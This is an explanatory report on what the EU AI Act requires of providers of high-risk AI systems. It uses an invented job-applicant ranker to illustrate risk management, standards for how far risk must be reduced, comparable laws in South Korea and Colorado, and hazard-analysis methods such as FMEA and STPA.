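# Can developers mitigate the harms of high-risk AI systems as the law requires?

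## What must the developer of a high-risk AI system do?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. Most AI software faces light rules or none. High-risk AI systems fall between these groups, and companies may sell and use them in the EU only if the systems meet requirements that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the work of meeting them falls to the developer, which the Act calls the "provider".

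The main requirement is to manage risk. The provider must identify the risks its system poses, reduce them as far as is "technically feasible" (which the Act does not define), and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The other duties, such as those on data, documentation and human oversight, mostly serve the same purpose.

### Two routes into the category

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies when the system is a product covered by the EU laws in the Act's Annex I (medical devices, lifts and toys, for example), or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case.

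In July 2026 the EU's legislators narrowed this route. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or optimizes performance does not count. The legislators also stopped applying the high-risk requirements directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission is to write matching rules into the EU's machinery regulation.

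The other route depends on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named under each area count, though the Commission can amend the list. The employment entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

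An invented example of such a product is a system that ranks job applicants. A software company trains it on 50,000 past applications and the hiring decisions that followed. An employer uploads 1,000 applications for a vacancy, 600 from men and 400 from women. The ranker scores each CV from 0 to 100 and sorts the applications by score. A recruiter looks over the list and normally invites the top 100 applicants to interview.

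The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a matching tool almost identical to this product. It compares CVs with a job description, produces a ranking such as "top 5 candidates" and lets recruiters override it. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision, and a low rank could exclude candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities.

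### The exemption

Some Annex III systems do such minor work that the full set of duties would be out of proportion. Article 6(3) exempts a system if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
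- it performs a task that is merely preparatory to an assessment.

The European Commission's draft exempts recruitment software that schedules interviews, checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register, or files CVs in a searchable database. Software that attaches a score or a label such as "less useful" to an application is very likely not exempt, because that is a value judgement.

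The four conditions don't matter for the ranker, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of them. Profiling here means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work, which is essentially all the ranker does.

According to the Commission, a provider also cannot change the classification by adding a human reviewer, because the system's purpose stays the same (the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway). Splitting the ranker into a CV reader, a scorer and a sorter does not change it either, because the Commission assesses modules together when their joint output influences a decision. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service does little if the sales brochure promotes the system for hiring.

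Still, the provider is the first to decide whether its system is exempt, and no authority has to agree before the system is sold. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must document the assessment before sale, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to national authorities on request.

The guidelines are provisional. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them, but the draft came out on 19 May. Consultation closed on 23 July, and in early September the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still showed a draft. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the Commission plans to finish before the high-risk rules take effect but has no formal timeline for adoption. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.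 Little of this affects the ranker, because the entry on evaluating candidates and the rule on profiling are both in the Act itself.

### Who carries the duty

The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Deployers also have duties, such as following the instructions for use, but the provider must design the risks out.

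The European Commission explains in the general part of the draft that an employer becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on the ranker, substantially modifies it, or puts an ordinary AI tool to a high-risk use. Under the 2026 amendment, the original company must then cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

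### The vocabulary of risk

A system's intended purpose is the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The ranker's intended purpose might be to sort applications for office jobs, with a recruiter reviewing the list. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It is easy to foresee that a recruiter with a full inbox might reject everyone below rank 100 without reading their applications, or that a manager might feed in the files of existing staff to decide whom to dismiss.

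A hazard is a potential source of harm. The Act uses the word without defining it, but this is its usual meaning in product safety. Risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken measures.

An example with invented numbers shows how these fit together. Suppose the ranker garbles the dates in CVs that have a two-column layout. The garbling is the hazard and a lost interview is the harm. If each vacancy draws 1,000 applicants and 2% of them send such CVs, 20 CVs are garbled. If one in ten of those 20 applicants would otherwise have reached the top 100, two people per vacancy lose an interview. Over 400 vacancies a year, the provider should expect 800 lost interviews. Suppose a repair then catches three-quarters of the garbled CVs. The expected number falls to 200 a year, and the residual risk is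 those 200 lost interviews, weighted by how much a lost interview matters. Employers would not notice the problem or the repair, because they interview 100 people per vacancy either way.

That is a fairly mild hazard. The ranker could do worse:

- It could learn from past hiring decisions to mark down career breaks, and so mark down women, which would breach their right to equal treatment.
- It could infer an illness or a pregnancy from a gap in a CV and expose it to the recruiter, a harm to privacy.
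- If an employer used it to hire crane operators, a well-worded CV from someone who cannot safely operate a crane could rise to the top, and colleagues on the site would bear the danger.
- Repeated rejection, from many employers who all bought the same ranker, could damage an applicant's health, though tracing that damage back to the software would be hard.

### The cycle in Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider to carry out and document risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9* page (text as amended to 27 July 2026) describes this as a "continuous iterative process" that runs through the system's entire lifecycle.

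The provider must first identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when deployers use the system as intended. For example, a company that makes CV-screening software has to identify career breaks and two-column CVs as hazards before it can address them.

Then the provider estimates how probable and how severe each harm is, and evaluates the risk, which means deciding whether a risk of that size calls for action. These two steps cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A provider would be unwise to assume that it need only estimate the risks of misuse and not reduce them. Paragraph 2 leaves room for that reading, because it ties the measures to the risks found in the identification step, which mentions only intended use. But paragraph 5 refers to reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of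 paragraph 2.

The provider should reduce risks in a fixed order of preference. It should first eliminate or reduce them through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For the career-break problem, that could mean retraining the ranker so that gaps in employment no longer affect the score. Where a risk cannot be eliminated, the provider adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate, such as an alert when the top 100 contains far fewer women than the pool would suggest. Lastly, it informs deployers and, where appropriate, trains them. A warning in the manual is therefore a poor substitute for a fix the provider could have made. After these steps, the provider must be able to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

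The provider tests the system to pick the right measures and to show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Testing takes place during development as appropriate, and in any event before the system goes on the market. The provider must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. For the two-column problem, the company might commit to garbling no more than 0.5% of all CVs, and only then run the test. If it set no threshold first, it could look at the result and declare it good enough.

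Once the ranker is in use, the provider gathers data through a post-market monitoring system, looks for risks it had missed, and repeats the process. If an employer complained that the ranker ranks applicants with foreign degrees near the bottom, the provider would start again at the identification step.

Throughout the cycle, the provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which would matter if an employer used the ranker for apprenticeships. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. It may well not cover the dangers of a labour market in which every employer uses the same software.

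### What Articles 10 to 15 add

The remaining requirements deal with particular sources of risk. The European Parliament and Council listed their concerns in the preamble to the 2026 amendment: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties, and a lack of transparency.

Article 10 sets quality criteria for the training, validation and testing data, and requires the provider to look for and correct biases in the data. Article 11 requires technical documentation showing that the system complies, with a simplified form for smaller companies. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers the information they need to understand the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system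 effectively while it is in use. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These requirements can conflict. Detailed logs help the provider trace an error in the ranker, but they expose more of each applicant's personal data if there is a breach. Article 9 requires providers to consider such interactions and strike "an appropriate balance", but it gives no formula for doing so.

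Before sale, the provider also puts the system through a conformity assessment, the procedure for checking it against all these requirements.

### When the duties apply

These duties do not apply yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the ranker, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law. The original Act set these dates at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, and papers written before the summer of 2026 give those earlier dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* observes that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required".

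If the company lawfully puts the ranker on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Private-sector systems have no such deadline, which leaves a large gap for software that hardly changes. The rule also leaves room for argument about which retraining counts as a significant change when a provider retrains its ranker every few months.

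### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with an enforcement decree, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law separates "high-impact" systems, the category closest to the EU's high-risk one, from "high-performance" systems. A single system can fall under both sets of rules, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* from the Stimson Center, a think tank. ERP Today's *South Korea's AI Basic Law Takes Effect in 2026* lists duties for qualifying systems that resemble the EU's, including risk assessment, notice to users, documentation and human oversight. The penalties are much lighter so far. AlgeriaTech, a news site, puts the maximum fine at 30 million won per violation and reports that fines are on hold until 22 January 2027, though the ministry can already order corrections and suspend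 services. Before the law took effect, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected a grace period of several years.

Colorado has moved away from the European model. Its 2024 AI Act, the first broad law of its kind in a US state, imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Colorado delayed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, before the original took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) raised the possibility in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI would delay it. The law covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions", including decisions about job applicants, as Proskauer, a firm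 that advises employers, confirms. It drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. It also drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*; the state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation of the duties that remain. Those centre on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The company that built the ranker would thus have substantial paperwork to complete, but this law would not require it to find and fix the career-break problem before sale.

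## How far must a risk be reduced?

Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets two conditions, without a numerical threshold for either. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and the risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable". A system can meet one condition and fail the other. It may still be dangerous after the provider has tried every known fix, or it may be fairly safe even though the provider has left an easy fix undone.

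The Act defines neither phrase, so the available guides to their meaning are older safety law, the Act's drafting history, a small body of scholarship and a draft European standard.

### Design, then controls, then information

The Act's order of preference has long been used in product safety. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) compares it with ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. The guide puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A guard on a saw, for example, works whether or not the worker has read the manual. Schuett gives the example of a language model that produces toxic text. The developer should first retrain the model to produce less of it, then filter what remains, and then inform and train users.

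The design duty in Article 9(5) covers risks "identified and evaluated", so a provider that looks for risks carelessly has less to reduce, at least formally. Control measures are for risks "that cannot be eliminated". A provider therefore can't install an alert in place of a design change that would remove the hazard. Controls and training are required only "where appropriate", but the duty to inform deployers has no such qualification.

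The provider must also consider how much knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have. If the company sells its ranker to small shops with no personnel department, it cannot count on the shopkeepers to interpret a confidence score.

The acceptability condition also covers the system as a whole, so a provider cannot show that a product is acceptable by assessing each hazard only on its own. If each of forty hazards causes 25 applicants to lose an interview every year, each might look tolerable, but together they cause applicants to lose 1,000 interviews a year.

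### Two older safety tests

When the Commission drafted the Act, safety law already had two tests for how far to reduce a risk. One is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which excuses a company from a precaution only if the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The leading English authority is a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. Under this test, a company must take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. In some versions, the greater the danger, the further the cost must exceed the benefit before the company is excused.

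The other test, which the EU applies to medical devices, is reduction "as far as possible". The law defines this as reduction that does not harm the balance of benefit and risk, so it does consider the product's usefulness. The usual example is an electrosurgical unit. Its manufacturer doesn't have to lower the power so far that the unit becomes safer but useless.

In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let device makers treat the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which takes cost into account. The European edition of 2012 then required them to reduce all risks without "room for economic considerations". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the trade group of the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing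 risk". One piece of trade advice was that manufacturers who wanted to consider the economics should do so in a separate document.

### From "possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's April 2021 proposal took the phrase "as far as possible" from medical device law but left out that law's definition of it, which refers to benefits. On a strict reading, the company behind the ranker would have had to keep reducing risks regardless of the effect on its budget or its product's usefulness.

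The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to confine Article 9 to the risks most likely to occur, and to those that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design or technical information. In June 2023, the European Parliament replaced "possible" with "technically feasible" and asked for "appropriate and targeted" measures. It wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with help from experts and outside stakeholders when relevant, and providers to weigh their measures against the system's potential benefits.

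The final Act combines parts of these texts. The legislators adopted Parliament's phrases "technically feasible" and "appropriate and targeted", and the Council's limit to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate. They left out "reasonably" before "judged", the role for experts and stakeholders, and the weighing against benefits. Both sides of the argument about cost can therefore find support in what the legislators accepted or rejected.

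### The case for reasonableness

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote while the three institutions were still negotiating, and they criticized the Commission's phrase "as far as possible". They argue that a developer can always add one more safeguard to an AI system, so companies cannot tell when they have complied with a duty that has no stopping point. Companies will stop somewhere anyway, and if the law forbids them to consider cost, they will consider it privately and give another reason for stopping. The experience with medical devices supports this, although one piece of trade advice does not show how many manufacturers followed it.

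The alternative they favour draws on the law of negligence, where courts consider four things: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the precaution costs, and how much it reduces the usefulness of the activity. Their example of the last is a speed limit of five kilometres an hour, which would make roads much safer but cars far less useful. Similarly, a safeguard can make an AI system worse at the job that justified it, such as catching errors in medical or financial decisions.

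Reasonableness can also count against the provider. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would reject a system whose risks were too great for its benefits, even if the provider had done everything possible to reduce them.

They take the objections seriously. People disagree about how to weigh a right against a cost, and the company that does the weighing saves money if it decides doubtful cases in its own favour. Under a strict rule, careless companies can at least see that the regulator is serious.

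Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that the strict rule also involves value judgements, because it relies on the "state of the art". In practice that means whatever leading companies and standards committees are doing, which can loosen for bad reasons. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept, which they interpret as an attempt to keep up with OpenAI. They want regulators and affected groups to take part in the judgement, and uncertainty to be resolved in favour of precaution. They preferred Parliament's "technically feasible" to the Commission's wording, but thought it still too strict unless other parts of Article 9 softened it. They suggested ALARP, which needed no softening, as a compromise.

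Schuett, who also analysed the draft, gives a simpler rule in which a risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it. He adds that the provider's own appetite for risk does not decide whether a risk is acceptable, because the Act exists to protect other people's health, safety and rights. He found almost no other guidance and thought more was urgently needed.

### One hazard, three steps

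The ranker's errors on two-column CVs show why the choice between these tests matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ranker garbles 8,000 CVs a year, so 800 applicants miss out on an interview. The company could take three design measures, each adding to the one before.

| Design measure | Yearly cost | Interviews saved per year | Cost per interview saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the CV reader to recognise columns | €40,000 | 600 | €67 |
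| Add a second reader that checks dates against an image of the page | €60,000 | 150 | €400 |
| Develop a reader from a method that has worked only in a research laboratory | €2,000,000 | 40 | €50,000 |

Suppose the company values a lost interview at €200. If it compares costs with benefits, it will only rewrite the reader. Under ALARP it must also add the second reader, because a cost of twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate, but it can skip the laboratory method. Under "as far as possible", which excludes economic considerations, it must attempt all three.

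The rewrite and the second reader are both "technically feasible", because engineers know how to build them. The rewrite alone cuts garbling from 2% to 0.5% of CVs, which meets the threshold the company set for its tests. On a literal reading of Article 9(5), however, the company would still have to add the second reader.

With both readers in place, the ranker garbles 500 CVs a year and 50 people lose an interview. The company then adds a control measure. When the dates on a CV make no sense, for example when a job ends before it begins, the ranker withholds a score and sends the CV to the recruiter. This catches 300 of the 500 garbled CVs, including 30 of the 50 that would have cost someone an interview. But busy recruiters read only half of the CVs sent to them this way, so the measure saves 15 interviews.

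Information and training come last. The manual explains what a missing score means, and after a short course, recruiters read nine in ten of these CVs instead of half. That raises the number of interviews saved to 27 and leaves a residual risk of 23 lost interviews a year, down from 800.

Whether 23 is acceptable depends on more than the number. If recruiters sorting by hand would overlook far more good applicants, the system's benefit may well outweigh the loss. If the two-column layout is standard in one country, most of the 23 will share a nationality, and the company has an equal-treatment problem as well as a software fault. The €200 is the weakest figure in the calculation. Another company could defend €2,000, and then even a simple cost-benefit comparison would require the second reader.

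### Feasible in the laboratory or in the trade?

In ordinary English, something is technically feasible if somebody can do it. By that definition, a method that works in one research laboratory might count as feasible, and the company would have to spend its €2 million.

The rest of the Act suggests a less demanding reading of "technically feasible". Under Article 8, providers must meet all the requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards bodies, explains that term as currently and generally accepted good practice in technology, which does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". If "technically feasible" depends on the state of the art, the company does not have to use the laboratory method for now.

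The company may not ignore the residual risk forever, because Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life and good practice in AI changes quickly. Once competitors sell document readers based on the laboratory method, the company can no longer treat the risk as unavoidable.

This reading has two problems. First, the legislators wrote "technically feasible" in Article 9(5) and "state of the art" elsewhere, and a court could decide that the two terms mean different things. A company already running an unusually good fix on its own servers would struggle to argue that the fix is infeasible just because no other company has one. Second, Fraser and Bello y Villarino found the definition of the state of the art close to circular because it is unclear whether standards should follow good practice or decide what it is. Many methods also fall between research and common industry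 practice, such as one that researchers have published as free software and three companies use. Neither the Act nor the definition settles whether such methods count as state of the art.

### Does cost count?

The word "technically" suggests that cost does not limit the duty, since a measure can be technically feasible but ruinously expensive. The legislators also had wording about reasonableness and benefits available to them, but left it out of paragraph 5.

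But the text that the European Commission publishes uses similar wording nearby. It covers only risks that providers may "reasonably" mitigate, and it calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" between requirements. The Act also lists support for innovation among its aims. Some legal scholars who have written about the final text think the change from "possible" to "technically feasible" made it possible to weigh costs against benefits. Others doubt that a system's usefulness can justify its risks, since the high-risk rules hardly mention benefits.

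Cost seems easiest to defend as a reason for choosing between two measures that work about equally well, or for leaving a remote risk unreduced. It is harder to defend as a reason to skip an effective design change that others in the industry already make. Suppose a licence for a good commercial document reader costs €1 million a year and would save 40 interviews. Under ALARP, the company could decline to buy it because each interview saved would cost €25,000, but the literal text of Article 9(5)(a) would still require the purchase. Courts have not yet had to choose between the two standards, and until they do, a company that relies on cost should at least write down its reasoning.

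It is also unclear whether a provider can stop early because a risk is already small. Schuett writes that a provider that finds a risk acceptable at the evaluation stage can record the decision and finish. But he also writes that a provider can judge a risk acceptable only after taking all three steps to the required standard. Stopping early would spare companies work on trivial hazards, but the stricter reading fits the wording of paragraph 5 better, because the duty to reduce risks by design contains no exception for risks that are already low.

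### When no feasible measure is enough

Suppose the company has done everything feasible and the ranker is still too dangerous for one of its uses, such as hiring crane operators.

Schuett concludes that a provider must stop developing and deploying a system if it cannot reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. He concedes that this is not explicit in Article 9 but calls it a logical consequence of the process. The final text supports him. Measures "shall be such that" the residual risk is judged acceptable, so a provider that has taken every feasible measure still does not comply if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and it may not sell a high-risk system that fails the requirements.

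Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate. A sensible reading is that this excludes only dangers that the provider's design and information cannot influence, such as a shortage of jobs. The crane hazard would still be covered, because the company can at least warn employers about it. If paragraph 3 excluded every risk that nobody can mitigate, the worst hazards would not have to pass the acceptability test, which would be a strange result for a safety law. That reading would also be hard to reconcile with paragraph 5, which expressly covers risks "that cannot be eliminated".

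The company would seldom have to scrap the whole product. It could redesign the ranker not to process vacancies for crane operators and other safety-critical jobs, and exclude those jobs from the intended purpose. That would remove the hazard, though the company would lose some sales. Removing the hazard is harder when a system's main use is the dangerous one.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

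Paragraph 5 requires that the risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who makes that judgement. The provider runs the risk management system, so it judges first, and CEN-CENELEC take the same view in their draft standard, prEN 18228 (May 2026). If the final version becomes a harmonised standard, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The draft is still out for comment, and the standards bodies warn that it may change without notice.

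The draft builds on risk management for product safety, and its structure resembles that of Article 9. Management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the provider draws up acceptability criteria, a risk management plan and a file of records. The provider then identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each and evaluates it against the criteria. A separate chapter covers testing, including test plans and trials in real-world conditions. Risk control follows, starting with a "hierarchy of risk control" and then implementing the measures, verifying them and evaluating the residual risk of each hazard. The provider separately evaluates the overall residual risk, reviews the whole process, and keeps collecting information once the system is on the market.

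For the ranker, the company would set its criteria through a process that its management is accountable for, then compare the 23 lost interviews with those criteria. The draft treats setting criteria for individual hazards and for the overall risk as separate tasks, so the company would still consider the forty-hazards problem.

An informative annex, which offers guidance but adds no requirements, covers how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set criteria for acceptable interference with them. Acceptable risk is hardest to define for rights, because the usual product-safety method multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity, and few people would accept a rule that lets a company discriminate against a certain number of applicants a year. Even a provider that wants to treat everyone fairly has to choose between measures of fairness that can conflict.

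CEN-CENELEC chose not to specify acceptable levels of risk in its draft, which instead requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability". This is reasonable, because one document has to serve makers of exam software, credit scores and surgical robots, and no single number would suit them all. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that standards bodies had the legitimacy or the human rights expertise to set such levels. The draft does not resolve that concern, because it leaves the decision to companies with a commercial interest in the answer. One maker of recruitment software could set its ceiling at 25 lost interviews a year and a competitor could set it at 500. Both would have objective criteria, and an authority that thought 500 too many would have to argue from the Act itself.

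## Can developers find the risks in advance?

Developers can reduce only the hazards they know about. They can find many of these before release, but studies have found large gaps between the harms teams predicted and the harms recorded. Developers also often overlook harms to people's rights.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to identify risks but does not list any. Later articles mention some, scattered among rules on data, human oversight and security.

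### The risks that the Act mentions

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) gathered the scattered risks into one list in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. The team, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 separate statements and removed 24, leaving 87. Four of those removed were in Article 8, which only requires compliance with the articles that follow. Seven permitted something instead of requiring it, six concerned bodies such as the European Commission, and seven only introduced other requirements.

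Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted the 87 by whether each mainly requires dealing with a risk specific to AI (such as biased training data), running a process, or producing a document. When the raters disagreed, more confident votes counted more.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
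| 10: Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Only 31% of the requirements concern AI-specific risks, and none of those is in Article 9. The legislators left providers to work out which risks their systems pose.

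The raters also wrote down the cause of harm behind each requirement they linked to an AI risk. Two researchers merged the raters' 107 labels into 40 "risk sources". Seventeen concern problems with data, such as mislabeled examples or unrepresentative samples. Thirteen concern the people who use the system, including automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Ten concern accuracy, robustness and attacks.

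This list helps the company that sells the applicant ranker find some of its risks, but not all. "Harmful data bias" leads fairly directly to the career-break problem, and "automation bias" to the recruiter who rejects everyone below rank 100. The garbled two-column CVs fall under "insufficient accuracy", which is too general to help anyone find the fault. No entry covers the applicant who is scored by the same ranker at every employer in town.

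Schnitzer and colleagues name three gaps in the Act's explicit requirements: explainability, distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use) and emergent behaviour (behaviour that developers did not plan). They have not yet formally compared their list with any other. The first two gaps may be narrower than they sound, because the 40 sources include output that people cannot interpret and a general lack of robustness.

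The count of 27 AI-specific risks is less certain than the counts of documents and processes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement was 0.61 for the risks, compared with 0.73 for documents, 0.66 for processes and 0.69 overall. One pair of raters reached only 0.46 for the risks. All four raters work at the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues accept that agreement shows the raters were consistent but not that they were correct; lawyers might have sorted the text differently. The study covers only Articles 9 to 15 as originally published, and its list of risks mixes broad entries, such as vulnerability to attack, with narrow ones, such as poisoned training data. Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a minimum that providers should extend.

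### Checklists and taxonomies

The simplest way to extend it is to take a longer list of known risks and ask whether each one could arise in the system. Researchers call such a list a taxonomy if it sorts the risks into categories. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 such taxonomies.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a collection of published frameworks for classifying AI risks, divides the risks into 24 areas. The average framework covers 8 of them, the narrowest covers 1 and the broadest 20. Some of the areas are irrelevant to a hiring tool, but a provider that uses only one framework could easily miss a relevant one.

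Suppose the company builds its ranker on a language model and uses a well-known list of ten language-model weaknesses to look for risks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares that list with a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the list's scope, including cases of discriminatory hiring tools. The list covers only technical weaknesses, so a company that relied on it alone would miss the ranker's most obvious danger, discrimination.

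### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which aerospace and car makers have long used, starts from the system itself rather than from a checklist of problems other people have had. A team with mixed expertise draws the system as a series of parts or steps and asks how each one could fail, why, and with what effect. The team then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three scores, and deals first with the failures that have the highest totals.

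For the ranker, part of the result might look like this, with invented scores:

| Part | Failure | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV reader | Garbles dates in two-column CVs | 5 | 7 | 8 | 280 |
| Scorer | Marks down career breaks | 8 | 7 | 9 | 504 |
| Sorter | Lists tied applicants by surname | 3 | 9 | 6 | 162 |
| Recruiter's screen | Hides applicants who have no score | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |

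This is a reasonable number of risks to find. The fault in the recruiter's screen would even undo one of the company's safeguards, which sends CVs with impossible dates to the recruiter without a score.

But FMEA is designed to find parts that fail, so it can miss harms that occur when every part works. When a recruiter rejects 900 people without reading their applications, the reader, scorer, sorter and screen may all have worked correctly. They may also work correctly when a manager uploads the files of existing staff to decide whom to dismiss. A team could add the recruiter as a "part", but nothing in the method prompts it to.

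Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that multiplying the scores is also unsound. The scores only rank failures, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose a frequent nuisance scores 3 for severity, 8 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, while a rare disaster scores 8, 3 and 8. Both products are 192. If the team raises both severity scores by one point, the nuisance rises to 256 but the disaster only to 216.

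Shebl and colleagues also measured how many failures the method finds. Two experienced hospital teams in England used it to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers then compared the teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents that the same hospital trust had recorded over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the trust's own records. The 59% is a rough figure, because the sample is small and staff don't report everything that goes wrong.

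The method also gives different results when different groups use it. AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety website, summarises a study in which separate groups analysed the same process and did not reach similar conclusions about what could fail or how severe the failures would be.

A provider can use such disagreement to estimate how many hazards remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams analyse the ranker separately. One finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together the teams found 36, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. Colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low.

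Running two teams takes time, which is often short. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics for analysis and completed 8. They dropped 7 because the participants had no time.

### System-theoretic process analysis

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives the reason for using it on AI: some properties arise only when components interact, so an analyst who takes a system apart will miss them. The method has five steps:

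1. List the losses that must not happen.
2. List the hazards that could lead to them.
3. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, and what information comes back.
4. For each control action, ask what happens if someone fails to take it, takes it when it is harmful, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or carries on too long.
5. Turn each unsafe action into a rule that the design must enforce.

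For the ranker, one loss is that a qualified applicant misses an interview for a reason unrelated to the job. The diagram shows the ranker sending a list to the recruiter, the recruiter inviting or rejecting applicants, and the software company retraining the ranker on the people employers hire.

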